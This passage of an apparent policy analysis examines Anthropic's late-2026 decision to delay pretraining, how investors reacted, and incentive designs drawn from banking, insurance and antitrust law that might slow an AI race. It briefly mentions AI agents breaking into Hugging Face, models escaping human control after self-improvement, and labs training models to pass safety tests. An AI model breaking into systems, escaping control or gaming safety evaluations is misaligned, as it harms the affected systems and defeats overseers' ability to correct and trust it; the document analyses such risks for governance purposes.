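Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, at $106.45. If investors punish any lab that slows down, the shares should have fallen. But the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because several other things happening at the time could have raised the price.

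The shares had already risen about 11 percent on the previous trading day, before the announcement. The company was due to join a group of MSCI share indexes on 1 December, and funds that copy those indexes would have to buy its shares (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite also rose 1.45 percent on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

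Anthropic also published cryptography research that day, including a new attack on some methods designed to resist quantum computers, The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Rumours of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend. Some investors may have bought because they thought Anthropic's AI was more powerful than they had realised.

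The following days were no easier to interpret, because on 3 December Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join another index, the Nasdaq-100, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). At most, one can conclude that a six-week delay did not cause a panic. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

### Whether the steps were big enough

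Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it will need six more generations to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would then gain humanity 84 days, and only if nothing else advanced in the meantime. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. But if a rival took the company's place, its delay might not delay the disaster. Amodei and his critics most need to agree on whether it would.

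*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects using an AI Futures Project model of AI progress. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and those for the waiting periods assume that a lab keeps waiting the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Step | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
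|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the postponement would be slightly longer. He welcomes the waiting period as useful practice, but believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research soon and negotiate with China for a joint slowdown.

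Amodei defended the six weeks as "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

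Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. If Anthropic leads by three months, releasing its next model six weeks late would halve that lead, but it might delay dangerous AI by only days and so be of little use to anyone else. The delay is also short by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### How the explanations fared

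The table splits the view that leaders follow their own judgment into two rows, because leaders who mean their warnings should behave differently from leaders who don't.

| Explanation | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Labs would slow down once it no longer looked like incompetence, but none would go first | Releases continued for two months, then Anthropic went first |
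| Rank | No lab near the front would willingly give up six weeks | Anthropic did, though it may have lost little by it |
| Competition | Labs would do little alone and ask for rules that bound everyone | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and asked for a law requiring 60 to 90 |
| Own judgment, if the warnings are sincere | Leaders would take steps they thought useful, even at some cost | Anthropic delayed training and moved staff to safety work |
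| Own judgment, if the warnings are insincere | Promises would be free, and would fade once the shares were sold | Anthropic did more after selling its shares |

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is the most informative result, because Amodei chose both numbers for the same policy at the same time. He seems willing to slow down a little alone and several times as much if his rivals have to do it too, as the competition explanation predicts. He would have no reason to adopt any wait if he didn't believe in waiting, or to ask for a longer one if he thought 14 days was right whatever other labs did.

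Personal motives may also have played a part. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait partly to pressure from investors. The order of events is consistent with this, since Anthropic announced its delay only after it had the buyers' money. But shareholders can't vote Amodei out, and a founder who feared only his rivals would also have chosen a shorter wait for his company alone than for all companies together.

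Concern for reputation might also explain the slowdown. Over 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Amodei may have been trying to win back people Anthropic needs to hire. But concern for reputation could make a lab speed up to please investors or slow down to please researchers, so it predicts little unless we know whose opinion matters most to the lab's leader.

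Dan Ives, a technology analyst, predicted in September that Meta and other developers would use any slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. If they do, Anthropic may regret its delay, but a few days in December are too short a time to judge how the companies rank.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as self-serving. He argued that warnings of danger work as hype before share offerings and might conceal slowing growth. His argument fits Anthropic less well after November, because a company that had warned of danger only to sell shares could have stopped once it had sold them. However, some shareholders still had a reason to care about the price, because the owners of up to 303 million Anthropic securities could become free to sell them on 15 December.

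Almost all of this evidence concerns Anthropic. Altman said in September that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI's capabilities much further, according to Roytburg, yet OpenAI's known pauses followed its own failures. As of early December, no other lab seems to have announced a delay like Anthropic's that wasn't prompted by an accident. The other labs might be waiting for a law or waiting to see what Anthropic loses, or they might never have meant to slow down.

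Anthropic must decide in January whether to begin pretraining. If it extends the delay while its rivals release new models, fear of falling behind will look like a weaker explanation of its conduct. Starting on time would be weaker evidence, because Amodei could be satisfied with the progress on safety, worried about OpenAI or worried about his shareholders.

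## Which incentive designs weaken the pressure?

If AI leaders race because of how others pay and judge them, changing those incentives should slow them down, though it would do little about competition itself. Banks have the most experience with such changes because governments rewrote the rules on bankers' pay after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Deferred bonuses and clawback

A trader can earn steady profits for years by betting that house prices won't crash. If her bank pays her a bonus every January, she will have collected several before prices crash. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years later, so the bank can cancel it if losses or misconduct come to light first. Clawback means taking back pay she has already received. Both make her share losses that would otherwise fall on her employer or on taxpayers.

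After the financial crisis, European regulators required banks to defer part of key employees' bonuses for at least three years and, in some cases, to be able to claw back pay for seven years. The rules affected 1,641 people at Barclays alone (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*).

Banks can respond to such rules by changing the rest of the contract. In the 2022 version of their model, Hoffmann and colleagues found that moderate deferral reliably makes a manager more careful only if she has a good enough offer elsewhere. Suppose a rival would pay her $1 million now, and she wants 10 percent extra for each year she has to wait. Her bank must then promise her about $1.46 million, payable in four years, so she has more to lose if a reckless decision is discovered. But very long deferral always backfires in the model. A ten-year wait would raise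 the promise to about $2.6 million, and the bank may accept less care because rewarding it is so expensive.

Moderate deferral of pay might work at an AI lab because senior staff have excellent offers elsewhere. A rival can undo it, though, by paying a new recruit whatever she forfeits by leaving. British bank rules cover such "buy-outs", but a lab that adopted deferral on its own would have no protection against them.

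Britain loosened its rules on deferring bankers' bonuses in October 2025. *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, sets a minimum wait of four years for everyone the rules cover. Some senior managers had previously faced a minimum of seven. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus used to wait for £600,000 of it and now waits for £468,000. If her bank pays that in four equal annual instalments, she waits two and a half years for it on average, compared with about five before.

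The PRA found that 70 percent of the bad outcomes of bankers' risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years, and fewer than half within three. The other 30 percent or so surface after the last instalment of the bonus has been paid, when the bank has to claw back the money or cancel a later bonus.

The regulators made the change partly to help British banks compete for staff with banks in countries that have shorter waits. Britain had already removed its cap on bankers' bonuses (Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues, 2025). Competition can evidently weaken pay rules as well as caution, and a country that imposed strict pay rules on its AI labs would probably face similar complaints that the labs were at a disadvantage in hiring.

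There is little direct evidence that mandatory deferral of pay made banks safer, and a study of clawback gives some reason to doubt it. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that American companies which voluntarily adopted clawback manipulated their accounts less, but met their profit targets in other ways, such as cutting research spending. If a lab clawed back pay after unsafe releases, its managers might instead take risks in internal training runs, which outsiders rarely see.

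### Why owning more shares may not help

Regulators like banks to pay deferred bonuses in shares, on the theory that an executive who owns part of the company will look after it. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested whether this had worked at 95 large American banks. In 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options in their bank worth more than eight times a year's pay.

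Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes in them did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. When a chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger, a fairly typical difference between banks, the bank's share return over 2007 and 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower on average. Large cash bonuses and options, which critics had blamed for the crisis, were not associated with worse results.

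The chiefs did not sell their shares beforehand, and they lost a lot of money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chiefs probably took risks they thought would benefit shareholders. This resembles what Cheng and colleagues found about mortgage managers and their houses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also suggest that some chiefs may have expanded because they feared losing their jobs if they didn't.

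In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When both banks collapsed in 2008, the executives lost fortunes on the shares they still held, but they had already taken out these larger sums. Longer deferral would have kept more of that money at risk.

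Paying an executive in shares makes her think like a shareholder, which helps only if shareholders want caution. If they want the lab to race, more shares would give her more reason to keep the share price up.

A fixed sum paid later might work better. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found in 2015 that banks were less likely to get into serious trouble in the financial crisis if their chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred cash, which executives can lose if the bank fails. A lab could similarly promise an executive $10 million in five years if it has no serious accident, with nothing extra for winning the race.

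### What deferred pay can deter

No bonus scheme can punish anyone after human extinction, because no company would be left to withhold the money and nobody would be left to spend it. An executive whose decision adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction is already risking her own life. Deferring $10 million of her pay adds at most $100,000 to her expected loss, and only because she might otherwise have spent the money before the disaster.

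Deferred pay can deter accidents that people survive and can investigate, such as a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the theft of a model, or a criminal's use of a poorly protected model. Some of these come to light within weeks, so even a short deferral would cover them.

A lab could also cancel bonuses for conduct such as skipping a required test or hiding a bad result from evaluators, whether or not it causes harm. Such conduct might one day contribute to human extinction, and the lab can punish it long before then. But staff would then have a reason not to look for problems, because they can't be punished for skipping a test, or hiding its result, if nobody proposed it.

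Founders such as Zuckerberg and Amodei would barely notice any of this, because their wealth is in shares they already own.

### Giving investors more time

If investors and boards judged people over longer periods, the pressure to follow rivals would probably be weaker, because short-term results depend so much on luck. A fund manager who beats her index by 1 percentage point a year on average, with a tracking error of 6 points, will trail it in about 43 percent of years. Her chance of trailing it is still 39 percent over three years and 30 percent over ten, so clients need many years of results to recognise her skill. Linlin Ma, Yuehua Tang and Juan-Pedro Gómez found in 2019 that American mutual fund companies judge their managers over three years on average.

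Judging a lab's chief executive over longer periods could make her lab develop AI faster. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) studied shareholder proposals to reward executives for long-term results. Companies where such proposals narrowly passed went on to invest more in innovation than companies where they narrowly failed. For an AI lab, innovation largely means more capable models. A leader who expects the race between labs to end in two years would also know that a five-year assessment will reward the winner.

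A lock-up, which stops clients from withdrawing their money for a set period, protects a fund manager more directly. Julian Robertson's fund might have survived the technology bubble if its clients had been unable to leave. Mariassunta Giannetti and Bige Kahraman found in 2018 that hedge funds with tighter limits on withdrawals bet more heavily against long-lasting errors in share prices, which is consistent with fear of withdrawals holding other funds back.

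A lab's shareholders can't withdraw their money, but they can refuse to provide more. The equivalent of a lock-up would be a promise to fund the lab for several years, whatever its rank. SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI was nearly the opposite, because it was conditional.

Fund fees can reduce the temptation to gamble if they fall when a fund trails its index as well as rise when it beats it. Suppose a manager runs $1 billion and keeps a tenth of any gain over her index. A bet with equal odds of finishing 10 points ahead or 10 points behind earns her $10 million or nothing. On average she makes $5 million, while her clients make nothing relative to the index, even before her fee. If she also had to give up $10 million after losing, she would make nothing on average either.

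American law requires mutual funds' performance fees to be symmetric in this way. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake found in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (2003) that funds with such fees picked shares better than other funds did, but also took more risk, and took even more after bad results. Symmetry didn't stop managers from taking more risk to catch up. More encouragingly, Dass, Massa and Patgiri found that better-paid advisers held fewer of the most overpriced shares during the technology bubble.

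All these changes would let investors act on doubts about price, which may be unrelated to danger. A manager who has patient clients and thinks AI companies are underpriced would buy more of them.

### Taking rank out of bonuses and putting safety in

A company can stop rewarding executives for beating rivals by paying them only for its own results. In the formula given earlier, that means setting c, the weight on a peer's performance, to zero. Feichter and colleagues' study of American companies suggests this would make companies somewhat less aggressive, at least where they name each other as peers. But executives' pay would again rise and fall with luck that the whole industry shares.

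AI labs have little rank-based pay to remove. The pay plans at Alphabet and Microsoft compare each company with few AI rivals, and pay committees cannot take away the customers, money and recruits that may come with being first.

A company can also add safety to the bonus formula. Microsoft did so after its email breach. Britain's new bank rules encourage bonuses that reflect "any risk-management failures", according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

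Safety bonuses can pay out even in a year with a fatal disaster, as they did at the offshore drilling company Transocean. In April 2010 its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The company based its safety bonuses on how often workers were injured and how serious incidents could have been. Transocean told shareholders that, by those measures, 2010 was its "best year in safety performance", and its executives received the bonuses. After an outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

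Transocean could have scored well without cheating, because its measure tracked common accidents, which can fall while the risk of a rare disaster grows. AI labs would have the same difficulty measuring extinction risk, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

Executives can also improve a safety score without improving safety. If the bonus depends on the number of reported incidents, staff may report fewer. If it depends on a model's score on safety tests, the lab can train the model to pass those tests. If it depends on safety spending, managers can relabel other work as safety work. Evaluators who work inside the lab, as METR's have at Anthropic, could make this harder by choosing the measures themselves and changing them without notice. A bonus would still have to be large to matter to someone with billions of dollars in shares.

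### Directors without shares, trusts and capped profits

A chief executive who fears investors should feel freer to slow down if the people who can fire her have no money at stake. OpenAI's directors had no such stake in 2023, but staff and investors could overrule them in practice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet been publicly tested in this way.

Charitable foundations have long controlled several of Denmark's largest companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed more cautiously and survived longer than other companies. This suggests that a trust can protect a patient leader.

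But a foundation may also dismiss a chief executive for falling behind competitors. In May 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would leave as chief executive. It cited market challenges and the fall in its share price, after its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. The foundation had no shareholders of its own to pay, yet it evidently cared that the company was falling behind. The trustees of an AI lab could dismiss its chief executive for the same reason.

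Evidence from banks supports a more modest reform, which is to give risk managers more independence and standing. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on these qualities, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis took fewer extreme risks and had fewer bad loans. Stronger risk officers may not have caused the difference, since banks that were already careful may have been more likely to hire them. Still, a lab could easily copy the practice by giving its head of safety the power to delay a release.

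Public benefit status has been easy to drop. CNBC reported that xAI, which registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so an outsider harmed by Anthropic's AI could not sue on that ground. The status therefore allows leaders to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to.

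A profit cap reduces the reward for coming first. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money. Without a cap, a 1 percent chance of making 1,000 times one's money returns 10 times the stake on average, while a 10 percent chance of making 50 times returns 5 times the stake. With the cap, the average return on the riskier bet falls to the stake itself, so an investor would choose the safer one.

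OpenAI's cap on investor returns did not stop it from releasing ChatGPT in 2022 and setting off the race that followed. Investors could still earn up to 100 times what they put in, which left them a large incentive to race. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025, because new investors wanted uncapped returns and could have put their money into other labs. A cap on every lab's profits would avoid that problem, but only a government could impose one.

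### Protecting people who object

Staff who think their lab is going too fast often have better information than its directors. If speaking up could end their careers, the directors may hear only from satisfied staff, and a leader's mistaken optimism may go uncorrected. Protecting dissent is therefore one of the few designs that help when leaders follow their own judgment and that judgment is wrong.

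Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined how large American corporate frauds came to light in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. Of the employees they could identify, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to bring out information that protection alone does not, though it is easier to prove fraud than to prove that an AI lab is moving too fast.

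OpenAI used pay to discourage dissent. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company had told departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. Deferral and clawback can also discourage dissent, because an employee with millions of dollars still to come has more reason to keep quiet.

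California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, if those employees work on critical risks. The law probably protects an employee who can point to a model that escaped its controls, but it may not protect one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

### Making labs pay for the harm they cause

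A law that made labs compensate the people they harm would make a disaster more expensive for the labs' owners. In the earlier race, this could persuade both founders to go slowly. The law would work whether or not a leader believed her own warnings, as long as she expected a court to make her pay.

Courts can't collect more than a company has, which limits how much liability can deter it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose racing is worth $50 billion to a lab but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The added expected harm is $100 billion, so the lab should not race. But if the lab has only $1 trillion, it expects to lose $10 billion in damages, so racing is still profitable.

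In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose carelessness that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe also causes, on average, one smaller accident. Damages of $90 billion for that accident would raise the lab's expected loss to the full $100 billion. This is the only liability design here that could deter labs from risking extinction, because courts can collect the damages before a catastrophe happens. It depends on smaller accidents happening first and on judges being able to tell which ones were near misses.

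Compulsory insurance can also make companies take more of the harm they cause into account. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage or post a bond. About 5 percent of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small firms and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, but the largest producers, which could already afford to pay for their accidents, drilled as much as before. An insurance rule for AI might drive out reckless start-ups but hardly affect a company as large as Google.

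If an accident at an American nuclear plant causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the others must contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care whether its competitors are safe. A similar arrangement among AI labs would give OpenAI a reason to object if Anthropic neglected safety, though the sums would have to be far larger.

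Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude these risks from some policies. Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has caused few losses like the ones people fear most. Insurance can even increase risk if a lab's premium doesn't rise when the lab becomes careless, because the insurer then bears the lab's losses.

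### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the clause and its example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

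The promise addresses competition, because a lab that joins its rival no longer has to beat it. Whether the lab would want to keep the promise depends on what it gets in return. In the earlier race for a prize worth 100, each founder expected 25 if both went fast. Suppose one joins the other instead and they go slowly, with a 2 percent risk of disaster. If the founder who joins still loses 200 in a disaster, she needs about 30 percent of the prize to match the 25 she expected from racing.

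If she is so far behind that racing gives her a 20 percent chance of winning, she needs only about 2 percent of the prize. The clause is therefore easiest to keep when a rival is clearly about to win, but by then the leading lab may see little reason to accept help or slow down for it.

The wording leaves OpenAI free to decide when the promise applies. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or what counts as close, so nobody could show that the company had changed its criteria. He also thinks that keeping the promise might break the law. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but helping a rival would require the rival's consent, and a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, so the clause's effect on the race is unknown.

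### Agreeing to slow down

A rule that bound every lab would address competitive pressure most directly. In Gan's model, such a rule lengthened an 18-month race to 69 months. It is hard to establish such a rule without forming an illegal cartel.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which labs pause when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and resume when they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares the legal risk of four versions of the scheme.

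| Who commits to the pause | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Nobody; each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| The labs, in a contract with one another | High |
| Each lab, in a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint contract, but uncertain |
| Nobody; a law requires it | None |

Labs would want a joint agreement to include clear commitments, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. But as Felstead observes, those features also help prove that competitors have agreed to restrict output. A court might still weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason, but safety might not count as a benefit. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman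 Act", the main American antitrust law.

The lab heads' public support for pacing has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. They seek triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a legal waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk.

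The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that customers would get less for their money if the companies slowed down together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As they read it, the law allows a company to slow down alone, which lab leaders think is the least useful kind of slowdown.

Some lawyers think the labs exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than calls for a waiver imply. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead agrees that joint testing and reports of accidents would probably survive a legal challenge. But according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers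 contact their counterparts at other labs directly. Joint testing also does not involve an agreement to slow development.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption. A 1993 law already guarantees that joint research by companies is judged under the rule of reason, and can spare them triple damages, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the 2026 defence bill.

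By October the labs had gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

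The critics have a point, even if the labs are sincere. An exemption would let companies slow down without requiring it, and they could use the same meetings to agree on prices or keep out newcomers. It also wouldn't restrain a lab that refused to join, and in Polborn's model one such lab can be enough to end everyone else's restraint.

Polborn finds one advantage in going first. If competitors choose in turn and each can see the previous choice, they can settle on the most cautious level that the competitor most eager to race will accept. This favours public, verifiable steps by a single lab, which are also legal. But if the most eager competitor would race whatever the others did, no example will help.

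A law avoids both problems, since it would bind the lab that most wants to race, and complying with it is not a conspiracy. Amodei has proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier development. The last two would restrict speed directly. Such a law would constrain leaders whether they fear for their jobs, want to come first or don't believe their own warnings. It could still fail if labs moved their work abroad or hid it, or if a foreign lab caught up and ended political support for the limits.

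### Which designs fit which explanations

In the table, "neither" means the evidence comes from other industries or from theory alone. "Own judgment" covers leaders who think they should race and leaders who don't believe their own warnings.

| Design | Explanation it mainly addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral and clawback | Rank, where it brings early rewards | Finance, mostly indirect |
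| Longer assessment periods | Reputation | Neither (ordinary companies) |
| Lock-ups on investors' money | Reputation | Finance |
| Fees that fall as well as rise | Rank | Finance, mixed |
| Removing rank from pay | Rank | Neither (ordinary companies) |
| Safety measures in bonuses | Rank | Neither (oil drilling) |
| Directors without shares, and trusts | Reputation | AI companies, and Danish foundations |
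| More powerful risk officers | Rank and own judgment | Finance |
| Public benefit status | Reputation | AI companies |
| Capped profits | Rank | AI companies |
| Protected dissent | Own judgment | AI companies, and corporate fraud |
| Liability and insurance | Competition and rank | Neither (oil and gas) |
| Promise to assist a rival | Competition | Neither (never used) |
| Voluntary joint limits | Competition | Neither (theory) |
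| Limits set by law | All four | Neither (theory) |
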